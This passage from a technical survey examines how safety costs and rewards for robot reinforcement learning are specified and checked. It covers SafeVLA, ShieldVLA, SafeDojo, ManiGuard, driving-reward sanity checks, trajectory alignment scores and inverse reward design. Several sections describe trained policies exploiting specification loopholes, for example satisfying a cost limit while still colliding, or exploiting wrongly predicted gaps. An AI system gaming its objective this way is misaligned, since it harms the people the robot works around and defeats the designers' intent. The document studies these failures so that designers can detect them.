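Adding the five counts together can also hide an increase in one of them. For the robot trained only for success, collisions in corners and blind spots made up 96% of the cost, so a robot can meet the limit almost entirely by reducing those collisions. SafeVLA reduced them a great deal, but its cost for touching dangerous equipment was 0.065 per episode, compared with 0.020 for the robot trained only for success. (The original pretrained model was worse than either, at 0.218.) If these averages cover 200 episodes, as the rest of the experiment suggests, 0.065 and 0.020 amount to about 13 and 4 events, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate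 limit for dangerous equipment would have made the difference harder to overlook.

To look for omissions, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to examine what robots had done in the simulator and suggest further kinds of unsafe behaviour. They chose five of its suggestions, including fallen objects, misuse of electrical appliances and pointless spinning. SafeVLA had an average cost of 0.53 on these new predicates, compared with 11.14 for the robot trained only for success.

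This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original predicates had already flagged between 95% and 100% of the events that the new ones flagged. Zhang and colleagues present the overlap as a sign that the first list was representative, but it also means that the second test mostly counted the same events again. GPT-4 could only suggest dangers that had appeared in the simulator, so its suggestions could not include a startled child or a wet floor.

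### Using a model to judge danger

Hand-written predicates need a simulator that keeps track of every object. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, get most of the safety signal from camera images instead. A pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores each image from 0 to 1 on several criteria, which together form a rubric. For a small wheeled robot, the criteria and their weights are

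- how close the nearest obstacle is (5)
- whether the robot is heading towards it (4)
- whether the two are touching (5)
- how much of the obstacle is hidden (2)
- how little room is left to get round it (3).

Suppose an image gets scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. Its weighted total ρ is 3 + 2.4 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 7.8, out of a possible 19. To find out whether 7.8 is dangerous, Tayal and Nambi use a label for each whole episode that records whether anything unsafe happened in it. They give every image the label of its episode and fit a curve that converts totals into a safety margin,

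ℓ = −(a·ρ + b),

which is positive for images that the method treats as safe and negative for the rest. People therefore still choose the criteria and the weights. The model applies them to each image, and the episode labels determine where the line between safe and unsafe falls.

A second network learns to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will meet after a given action if it then acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid harm, so the network estimates the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues described. Training optimizes only for reward where the value is comfortably positive, and only for safer actions everywhere else.

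For testing, Tayal and Nambi counted unsafe events in the simulator instead of using the rubric scores, so the evaluation cost differs from the training cost. The two costs are still related, because the labels used to set the threshold record the same kind of events. The next table gives average cost and success rate. A run succeeds here only if it has no violations, which may be why SafeVLA's success rate for finding objects is 59% instead of the 86.5% in its own paper. The last column is for a version of ShieldVLA that replaces the rubric with a signal of whether a collision has occurred.

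| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA, rubric | ShieldVLA, collisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 2.66 (22%) | 1.30 (32%) | – |
| Small wheeled robot | 14.6 (34%) | 6.90 (54%) | 2.80 (31%) |
| Household robot, find | 1.82 (59%) | 1.44 (68%) | 1.60 (65%) |
| Household robot, find and pick up | 8.98 (34%) | 5.50 (49%) | 7.14 (60%) |
| Robot arm | 13.4 (34%) | 3.50 (45%) | 1.20 (25%) |

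Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's cumulative cost is 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, but the five reductions in their results table average only 47%. The average is 57% if ShieldVLA's cost for the simulated car is zero, as given in one sentence of the paper, instead of 1.30, as given in the table. On the two household tasks, which come from SafeVLA's own benchmark, the reductions are still considerable, at 21% and 39%.

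The last column suggests that most of the gain in safety comes from the second network and the way training uses it, not from the rubric. With only a collision signal, ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all four environments where Tayal and Nambi tried it, and for the wheeled robot and the arm its cost was lower than with the rubric. The rubric raised the success rate in three of the four environments, apparently because the robot can learn from graded scores how close it can safely go.

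This is fortunate, because the scores are poor. One measure of such a scorer is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unsafe image as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.55 on the household robot's images and 0.61 on the wheeled robot's images from just before contact, the latter only after Tayal and Nambi had added two criteria. The household figure may be too low, since a harmless image from an unsafe episode counts as unsafe. But some of the criteria are also unsuitable. One for the household robot is whether it saw an object earlier that is now out of view, which nobody could tell from the single image the model receives.

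*SafeDojo* (2026) considers only collisions and tries to predict them before the robot moves. A video model generates the images that a robot arm's cameras would probably record after a proposed series of actions. A small network then estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. It learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions, for each group of tasks. The simulator's record of contacts therefore determines what counts as unsafe, and the network extends this to new situations. If the arm spills a drink without touching an obstacle, the safety cost is zero.

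*SafeDojo* defines the cost of a trajectory as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities and sets a limit of 0.2. A robot could therefore hit an obstacle briefly in every trajectory and stay within the limit, since three steps of certain contact with no risk at any other step give a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19. The evaluation is stricter and counts a run as a safe success only if there were no actual collisions in the simulator. *SafeDojo* raised the rate of safe success by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative when obstacles stood near the target, as they had in training. When obstacles stood further away along the arm's path, it was only competitive with the best method that learned without a video model.

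It also had the highest average rate of safe success in five tasks on a physical arm, after adaptation with only collision-free demonstrations. Learning about collisions without breaking anything is an advantage. But the policy practices only in predicted video, so it can learn to exploit a wrongly predicted gap between two obstacles, just as search can exploit other false acceptances.

### When a model writes the cost

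Tayal and Nambi's model applies criteria that people wrote, whereas in *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the cost function's code. They defined a cost design problem, which consists of a constrained task, a training method and a fitness score F that rates any trained policy. The aim is to find the cost function C whose trained policy π_C has the highest F(π_C). If the constraint is an ordinary limit d on total cost, F could be the policy's return when its total cost is at most d, and a large negative number otherwise.

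The language model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code, and writes several candidate cost functions. Wang and colleagues add some imperfect ones of their own. A filter removes code that doesn't run, and a human reviewer rejects functions that clearly contradict the requirement. Next, the system trains a robot briefly with each candidate, scores the results and combines the candidates in proportion to their scores. The combined function goes back to the language model as the starting point for another round.

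The human reviewer can probably spot a term that rewards the robot for entering a hazard. A missing term is harder to spot because every line of the code may be sensible. The fitness score should expose the omission, but the language model writes the score too. If the prompt leaves out that the floor is slippery, the cost function and the score will probably both leave it out. In AutoCost, He and colleagues at least judged their candidates against an original cost they trusted.

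Wang and colleagues tested the system on one Safety Gym task with hazards in fixed positions. They measured how often the robot reached the goal and how often it entered a hazard, independently of the model's score. An unconstrained robot entered a hazard in 22% of episodes. With one fitness score written by the model and full training before each evaluation, the robot always reached the goal and never entered a hazard. With a different score, also written by the model, it entered a hazard in 1.3% of episodes and reached the goal in only 86.7%. The choice of score affected the outcome even on this very simple task.

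The system also adds the generated function to the reward as a penalty instead of keeping cost separate. It then trains with an ordinary algorithm, so the language model sets the weight of safety relative to the task.

More recent projects use models to write criteria in words or logical conditions. Tayal and Nambi collect pairs of images in which the scorer ranked the safe image as more dangerous than the unsafe one, and show them to a larger model, which proposes a criterion that would have ranked them correctly. For both the wheeled robot and the household robot, the new criteria were about being close to or blocked by obstacles. This is expected, because the process adds a criterion only when the scorer's ranking conflicts with the episode labels, so a harm that the labels ignore never prompts one.

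In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a vision-language model writes constraints for each new instruction. The model identifies the relevant objects and risks in the camera images, and a separate controller alters the robot's movements only when they would break one of the constraints. This could cover objects that no designer listed, but nobody reviews the constraints before the robot acts on them.

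### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules concern when something happens. A robot should close a jar before lifting it, for example. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The jar rule has roughly the form

(not lifted) W closed,

where W, "weak until", means that the first condition must hold until the second becomes true. It is "weak" because a robot that never closes the jar still complies if it never lifts it. Software turns each formula into a monitor that follows the simulation step by step and reports a violation as soon as one occurs.

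Peng and colleagues wrote rules for 200 household tasks with a robot arm. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. They suggest using the output of the monitors that check these rules as a training cost, but did not do so. The same monitors selected the demonstrations and scored the fine-tuned models, so here too neither step would detect a hazard that the rules omit.

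The fine-tuned models broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. Models without fine-tuning seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those safe runs the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate among runs in which the robot touched a relevant object, which was 21% to 42% for the fine-tuned models.

They then tested whether stating the rule in the robot's instructions helps. They trained separate versions of three models on instructions that left the rule out, stated it in words or stated it in logic, and tested each version on the same kind of instructions it was trained on. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

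| Task and model | Rule absent | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 39.0% | 26.5% | 30.8% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 48.7% | 36.0% | 43.4% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 69.7% | 58.4% | 66.7% |
| Stacking, π0.5 | 30.3% | 38.5% | 37.3% |
| Stacking, GR00T N1.6 | 61.8% | 68.7% | 59.5% |
| Stacking, SmolVLA | 77.8% | 75.4% | 80.8% |

In the jar task, stating the rule in words reduced violations by 11 to 13 percentage points in every model, and stating it as a logical formula reduced them by 3 to 8. Words may work better because the models had seen far more ordinary language than formulas in pretraining. In stacking, where the rule is not to topple or drop anything, neither form helped consistently. Peng and colleagues suggest that a stated rule helps only with tasks that are within a model's abilities. That doesn't fit π0.5 very well, because without the rule it had its lowest violation rate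 on stacking, and it did worse when the rule was stated.

"Rule absent" refers only to the instructions. All the demonstrations obeyed the rule, so the robots could have learned it by imitation. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the runs broke a rule that the robot had both seen in practice and received in words. A precise formula is therefore useful for detecting violations, but putting it in the prompt does not make a robot obey it. (Whether people can tell if a formula expresses what they meant is another matter.)

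Measured safety still depends heavily on what the designer counts as a safety rule. In one family of tasks, the robot has to clean a dirty container with a sponge before pouring food into it. The safety rule forbids touching or dropping the food, while the requirement to clean first belongs to the task goal. A robot that pours food neatly into a dirty container therefore fails the task without breaking the safety rule.

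### A lamp cord and a paint-soiled cloth

In a real home, whether an action is safe can depend on facts the robot can't see in its immediate surroundings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with thought experiments. In one, somebody asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Moving the lamp can drag the pitcher to the floor even if the robot's arm stays well clear of it.

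The methods above might all miss this hazard. *SafeDojo*'s network predicts contact between the robot and obstacles, but the robot may not touch any obstacle here. SafeVLA's test for unstable objects would classify a heavy pitcher as stable, because it doesn't move when the simulator pushes it with 0.2 newtons. Its predicate for fragile collections might register the fall, but only if the lamp and the pitcher belonged to a dense enough group of objects. A vision-language model could detect the cord if someone had given it a criterion about objects tied together.

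Some systems already adjust their safety restrictions to context. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments where a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. They also discuss 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred safety boundaries from camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The sample is small, but it is evidence from physical robots that specification errors can persist when enforcement works.

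In another thought experiment, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint is left on it. Tsai and colleagues propose a physical test in which the final scene always looks the same, but the cloth is only sometimes clean. A scorer that receives only the current image would have to give both cases the same score.

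Temporal logic can express the rule that the cloth must not touch the chair until the cloth is clean. But a monitor like *ManiGuard*'s starts afresh with each episode, so it would have no record of paint from an earlier task. It also relies on a simulator to report whether something is clean, which a physical robot has to find out for itself. Tsai and colleagues argue that an entry in the robot's task log is not enough, because the robot may have recorded the cleaning as complete even though it was interrupted. They would keep the restriction in force until the robot has checked that cloth, and have it use another one that it knows is clean in the meantime.

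## Checking a specification by comparing outcomes

A designer can find some specification errors without training a robot, by working out how the written reward, cost and limit score two outcomes and checking whether people agree. For the robot that moves a lamp, the glass pitcher might stay on the table in one outcome and end up in pieces on the floor in the other. If both outcomes have a cost of zero, the cost function doesn't account for breaking the pitcher.

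The more usual test is to train a robot and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can mislead. A robot may misbehave because of a fault in its training, and it may behave well even though the specification is wrong. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the written reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained robot goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the scores of B and C would have exposed the mistake.

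### Eight sanity checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks of this kind and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2020. The results show how researchers designed rewards in those years. For ten of the papers, Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole specification, usually by writing to the researchers. They designed the checks for a single reward function, but each has a counterpart for a separate cost and limit.

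One check is to look for terms that reward a way of behaving instead of a result, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some reward functions favoured staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, and one penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The team studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

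A shaping term in a cost function also counts toward the cost limit. If a lane change and a near miss each add 1 to the total, a car that changes lanes ten times to give cyclists room has the same total as a car with ten near misses. Extra costs can still help in training, as they did in AutoCost, but AutoCost evaluated the trained robots by the original cost alone.

### A crash or a parked car

Another check compares two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate the total reward of both outcomes for nine of the ten papers, and the crash scored higher in seven. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) The table gives four of their estimates, including those for the two reward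 functions that passed.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Choosing manoeuvres for a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for a crash in the crowd, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its later results match −2,342.)

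Knox and colleagues report that the CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore lowered the reward as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The motion planner's reward penalized driving below the desired speed, so a parked car lost thousands of points.

Penalties for delay can have the same effect on a car that is already on the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that gets a higher reward by hitting a fixed obstacle than by waiting. One of the seven failing reward functions subtracted 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision, which ended the episode. Under those two terms, a blocked car would lose 50 points by waiting out its 50-second episode, but only 10 by driving into the obstacle immediately.

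A limit below one crash per trip rules out a policy that always crashes, however much reward it earns. But if a crash adds only 1 to the cost and ends the episode, a limit of 25 permits both crashing and staying parked. The choice between them then depends on the reward, and the same seven specifications fail again.

### Kilometres per crash

People accept some risk of a crash whenever they drive, so Knox and colleagues also worked out how much risk each reward function accepts. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have equal expected reward. With G for the total reward of an outcome,

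G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a successful trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −10,000. Then 0 = 100p − 10,000(1 − p), so p is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. At this indifference point there are 100 successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 km = 1,005 km.

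The reward function prefers any driver who crashes less often than that to a parked car.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk from drinking over the legal limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, had an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash, a crash rate about 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers. The indifference point for crossing intersections was 0.11 km per crash. The comparison is rough because it sets short simulated drives against ordinary traffic, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter.

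By these figures, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. The reward function in the worked example therefore also fails, because its crash penalty of 10,000 is too small. The penalty would have to be a little over 20,000, which few people would guess from reading the code.

An advantage of constraints is that the designer can specify the crash rate directly, without solving an equation or knowing the rewards for other outcomes. A limit of 0.01 crashes per 10 km trip means one crash per 1,000 km (or 995 km if crashes end trips halfway). If an engineer doubles the reward for a successful trip to speed up learning, the indifference point in the example falls to 505 km per crash, but the limit does not change. A bad limit is also easier to challenge, because a reviewer can see that one crash per 1,000 km is worse than the drunk teenager's rate.

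A limit per trip still allows more crashes per kilometre when trips are shorter. If the same car moves to a district where trips are 1 km long, a limit of 0.01 allows a crash every 100 km, so a limit per kilometre would be safer to reuse.

A designer also should not copy an indifference point directly into a limit. The indifference point is the worst driving that scores at least as well as parking under the reward function. A robot trained on that reward may drive much better, because each crash it avoids still earns reward. A robot under a limit has no such incentive to do better than the limit requires.

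Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a robot drives badly at first, so a realistic crash penalty would teach it to stay parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. Lagrangian training can also start with a small penalty, but nobody chooses the final value in advance.

Another proposal is to price every outcome in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip were worth $20, the indifference point for fatal crashes would be about one death per 5.8 million km. A designer who prefers a limit could start from that calculation, and the public could debate the result.

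### Loopholes and warning signs

The remaining hard check is for loopholes that a policy has already learned. Knox and colleagues recommend editing a recorded trajectory just enough to remove its bad behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the bad version scores higher, there is probably a loophole. For a cost function, the designer would edit out the harm and see whether the total cost falls. If a robot with a contact sensor only at the front reverses into a shelf, the cost is zero with or without the collision.

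Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the papers' researchers had already removed them through tuning. Abouelazm and colleagues object that checking for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. But in 2024 they found no other published framework for validating reward functions.

Failing any of the other four checks is only a warning. The designer should look for missing attributes, since the specification gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Knox and colleagues list the people with a stake in a drive, including passengers, cyclists and nearby residents. A designer can ask how the vehicle might harm each of them, then check whether the specification has a term for that harm.

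Redundant attributes count the same harm more than once. A penalty for collisions and another for repair bills both cover damage to the car. In a summed cost, one dent would count twice toward the limit, and a designer who raised the limit to compensate would also permit more of every other harm. Separate limits avoid most of this problem. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reduces redundancy with an algorithm that selects terms to cover a set of objectives at the lowest cost. Those objectives come from people through a guided process, so a harm nobody mentions may still be missing.

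The check on trial and error is whether the designer adjusted the specification until the robot's behaviour looked right. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done so. A specification adjusted this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and surroundings in which the designer tested it. Knox and colleagues accept changes that reflect a better understanding of the task. By that standard, a designer may lower a limit after seeing what 25 collisions look like, but should not raise it just because the robot can't finish its job.

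The last warning sign is an incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step. If there is a constraint, readers also need the cost limit and the method of adding up costs. The length of a time step affects how strict the limit is. If each step in a hazard adds a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows two and a half seconds there at ten steps per second, but only half a second at fifty.

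### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single comparison can prove that a specification is wrong, but it gives little idea of how wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It needs a set of trajectories that a person has compared in pairs, a reward function and a discount factor. A program calculates the total reward of each trajectory, ranks the same pairs by those totals, and measures the agreement:

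σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y)).

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank correlation. P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result ranges from 1, for complete agreement, to −1, for a complete reversal.

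The items can also be mixtures of trajectories. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would probably rank it below. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. An indifference test would find the same disagreement, since this reward function ranks driving above parking whenever the chance of arriving safely is above 83%.

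Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the coefficient stays the same. Potential shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged if both trajectories in each pair start in the same state or have the same probabilities of starting in each state. Over an endless run, shaping subtracts only an amount that depends on the starting state, which cancels when both trajectories start alike. If the starts differ, some shaping term can reverse the ranking.

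People can rank only a limited number of trajectories. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions using 1,200 trajectories and again using smaller samples. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from all 1,200. The average rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100.

They then asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid world, in which an agent must avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same performance measure that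 decided which choices were right. A person's ranking would contain mistakes, and the comparison left out the time needed to produce it.

In a second, more demanding study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to touch down on a landing pad. This time one of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Six participants saw the coefficient after each change, and five saw only the total reward of each trajectory. The spacecraft trained on the first group's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower, though they made nearly as many changes to the weights, an average of 44 compared with 50. The difference in landings was statistically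 significant, but with groups this small its true size is very uncertain.

The most important detail for safety is a footnote's assumption that the eight features were sufficient to express the goal. Participants had to find good weights for a complete list, as Roy and colleagues did in their experiment with penalties. The study doesn't show that the coefficient helps anyone notice a missing term.

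Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, so that people don't have to adjust weights by hand. In the landing task, it reached a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the standard method of learning from preferences, but the difference could be due to chance. Soft-TAC gives very little influence to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, because they may reflect human error or context missing from the features. This could be a disadvantage for a cost function, because a comparison that no choice of weights can explain may be the best evidence that the function has no term for some harm.

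### Distances from a trusted function

Other measures compare two reward functions directly. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first removes potential shaping by replacing the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γ·R(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γ·R(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has raised or lowered the reward for leaving s, the average over other moves from s has changed by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a large sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

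D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Comparing two functions can reveal that they differ even where both produce the same behaviour in training. But to measure how wrong a written function is, the designer needs a correct one to compare it with, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that a designer without a trusted function could compare several learned ones with each other, because a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. That helps less if the methods all miss the same thing, for example because everyone who supplied labels watched the same camera.

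The comparison also depends on the sample of transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much reward a robot can lose by optimising the wrong function, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to a constant K. If the trained robot makes some transition 100 times as often as it appears in the sample, K is at least 100. Suppose 1% of sampled transitions are unsafe and a written cost function misses one in every hundred of them. Ignoring the shaping step, the correlation is about 0.995 and the distance is 0.05. Despite this small distance, the robot may learn during training to make the missed transitions routinely.

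Later measures fix some of these weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned functions on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values are unreliable. Its measure avoids this by using knowledge of how the world behaves. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC gives no general guarantee about the worst-case loss, at least as the paper defines it. STARC distances bound that loss above and below, but calculating them depends on the environment's transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers designers who have sampled only a few of the possible transitions. All these distances still require a trusted second function, whereas the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires only a person's rankings.

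### Ranking by harm, with the limit included

To check a cost function this way, people should rank trajectories by harm alone. If they are asked which trip was better overall, some will prefer a fast trip with a near miss to a slow one without, and a correct cost function will look wrong. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' experiments in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the rankings deliberately favoured aggressive driving. The learned weight on collisions fell to nearly zero, which matched those rankings but would be disastrous in a safety cost.

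Some of the pairs should also match in distance travelled. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that cost rose with distance travelled in a simulated racing task, so a ranking by cost was not a ranking by safety. A car that hardly moves causes little harm, which doesn't show that it drives safely.

For the warehouse robot described earlier, the intended costs of the detour, the aisle and the loading bay were 0, 1 and 3, but the faulty sensor changed the written cost of the loading bay to 1. A person who ranks the routes by harm agrees with the written cost on two of the three pairs. The aisle and the loading bay tie only under the written cost, so those are the routes to check. The coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

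Suppose the sensor misses two thirds of the people everywhere, so the written costs are 0, 0.33 and 1. The order is right and the coefficient is 1. EPIC would also give a distance of zero, because the written cost is a rescaled copy of the intended one. But the loading bay still meets the limit of 1. Scale can be ignored for a reward, which training only has to maximise, but it matters for a constraint, which limits the total to a fixed number.

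The designer therefore also has to ask whether each outcome is acceptable and compare the answers with the written cost and limit. People should judge whole batches of trips rather than single trips, because a policy can have one bad trip and still meet a limit on average cost. The batches should include some with an average cost just below the limit and some just above it. The table gives examples for a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.01 per trip.

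| Batch of 1,000 trips | Written cost per trip | Within the limit? | Possible reason if people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 light collisions | 0.008 | Yes | The limit is too loose |
| 12 light collisions | 0.012 | No | The limit is too strict |
| 7 light collisions and 1 at full speed | 0.008 | Yes | The cost ignores severity |
| No collisions, but 8 frightened people | 0 | Yes | The cost has no term for fear |

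Reporting each false acceptance separately is better than relying on an overall score. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and if the written cost reverses the order of just one pair, the coefficient is still 0.97, even if someone gets hurt in one of those two trajectories.

### Harms that nobody compared

These methods can't find a harm that appears in none of the compared trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from one region of the possible states and actions may not reveal errors elsewhere, and they recommend comparing varied trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. This is good advice, but it only helps find errors involving behaviour that at least one of those agents produces.

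If a harm occurs in one trajectory in a thousand, a random sample of 12 has a 1.2% chance of including it, and a sample of 1,200 has only a 70% chance. The high correlation between small and large samples in the grid world does not show that either would include such a harm, because a harm missing from both cannot make their scores differ.

Ranking trajectories can also miss a harm that appears in all of them. If the robot is always loud enough to damage hearing, the noise gives judges no reason to prefer one run to another. Asking them whether each run is acceptable could reveal the harm, if they hear the robot rather than watch silent video.

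Comparing the crash with the parked car was a good test because crashes are a familiar danger. For less familiar dangers, someone first has to produce a trajectory that contains the harm, perhaps by generating environments in which the robot behaves in ways its designer never imagined.

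## Finding the cases the designer did not foresee

A harm that nobody has thought of will not appear among the trajectories that people compare. A designer can respond by making the robot cautious wherever the specification is untested, or by having a program search for situations where the specification fails. Both approaches find mistakes, but they depend on earlier choices about what the robot can sense and what the simulator contains.

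### Treating the written function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer called Alice whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. She never considers lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later meets lava, the reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in.

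They propose that the robot should treat the written function as evidence of what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that a designer is likely to write a particular function if it leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she designed it for. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w a candidate for the weights she intended. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

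P(w) is the probability of the candidate before anyone sees the written function. φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the robot encounters on average when it follows w̃ in the design environment, so w·φ̃ is the intended reward for that behaviour. A larger β means a more competent designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function she could have written.

Suppose the design environment has a route over six squares of dirt and a shortcut over four squares of grass. Each square of dirt has a reward of −1, and the function Alice wrote sends the robot over the dirt. If she intended −3 for each square of grass, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −12, so her function picks the better route. If she intended −1, the shortcut is worth −4, so her function picks the worse route. With β at 1, equal starting probabilities for the two intentions, and one possible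 written function for each route, the formula gives a probability of about 89% that she intended −3.

The formula does not change the probabilities of the possible rewards for lava. No route in the design environment contains lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. If −20, 0 and +20 were equally likely before, they remain equally likely.

The robot then has to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it can reach a new goal by crossing four squares of dirt and one of lava, or by a detour over nine squares of dirt. The direct route is worth −24, −4 or +16, depending on the value of lava. The average is −4, so a robot that maximises the average will take that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour at −9. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

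"Inverse Reward Design" tests the idea in grid worlds with simulated designers. The robot avoided lava much more often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor features. It did considerably worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, which hid the fact that the terrain was new.

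The same inference could apply to a cost function, with the robot required to stay within its limit under every plausible version of the cost. This would make the robot cautious about things that were absent during design, but not about things that were present and overlooked. Suppose a vase stands in the design environment, the written function sends the robot through it, and Alice doesn't notice. φ̃ then includes a broken vase, and under the formula, this is evidence that she doesn't mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their simple model of designers' errors does not cover systematic bias, and they expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential.

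### Choosing environments that expose errors

In practice, designers write a function, find a situation where it fails, revise it and repeat. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, try to speed this up by having a program choose the next situation. The program keeps a large set of candidate functions, weighted by the formula above. For each possible environment M, it estimates

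information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer revises the function for M,

and shows the designer the environment with the highest value.

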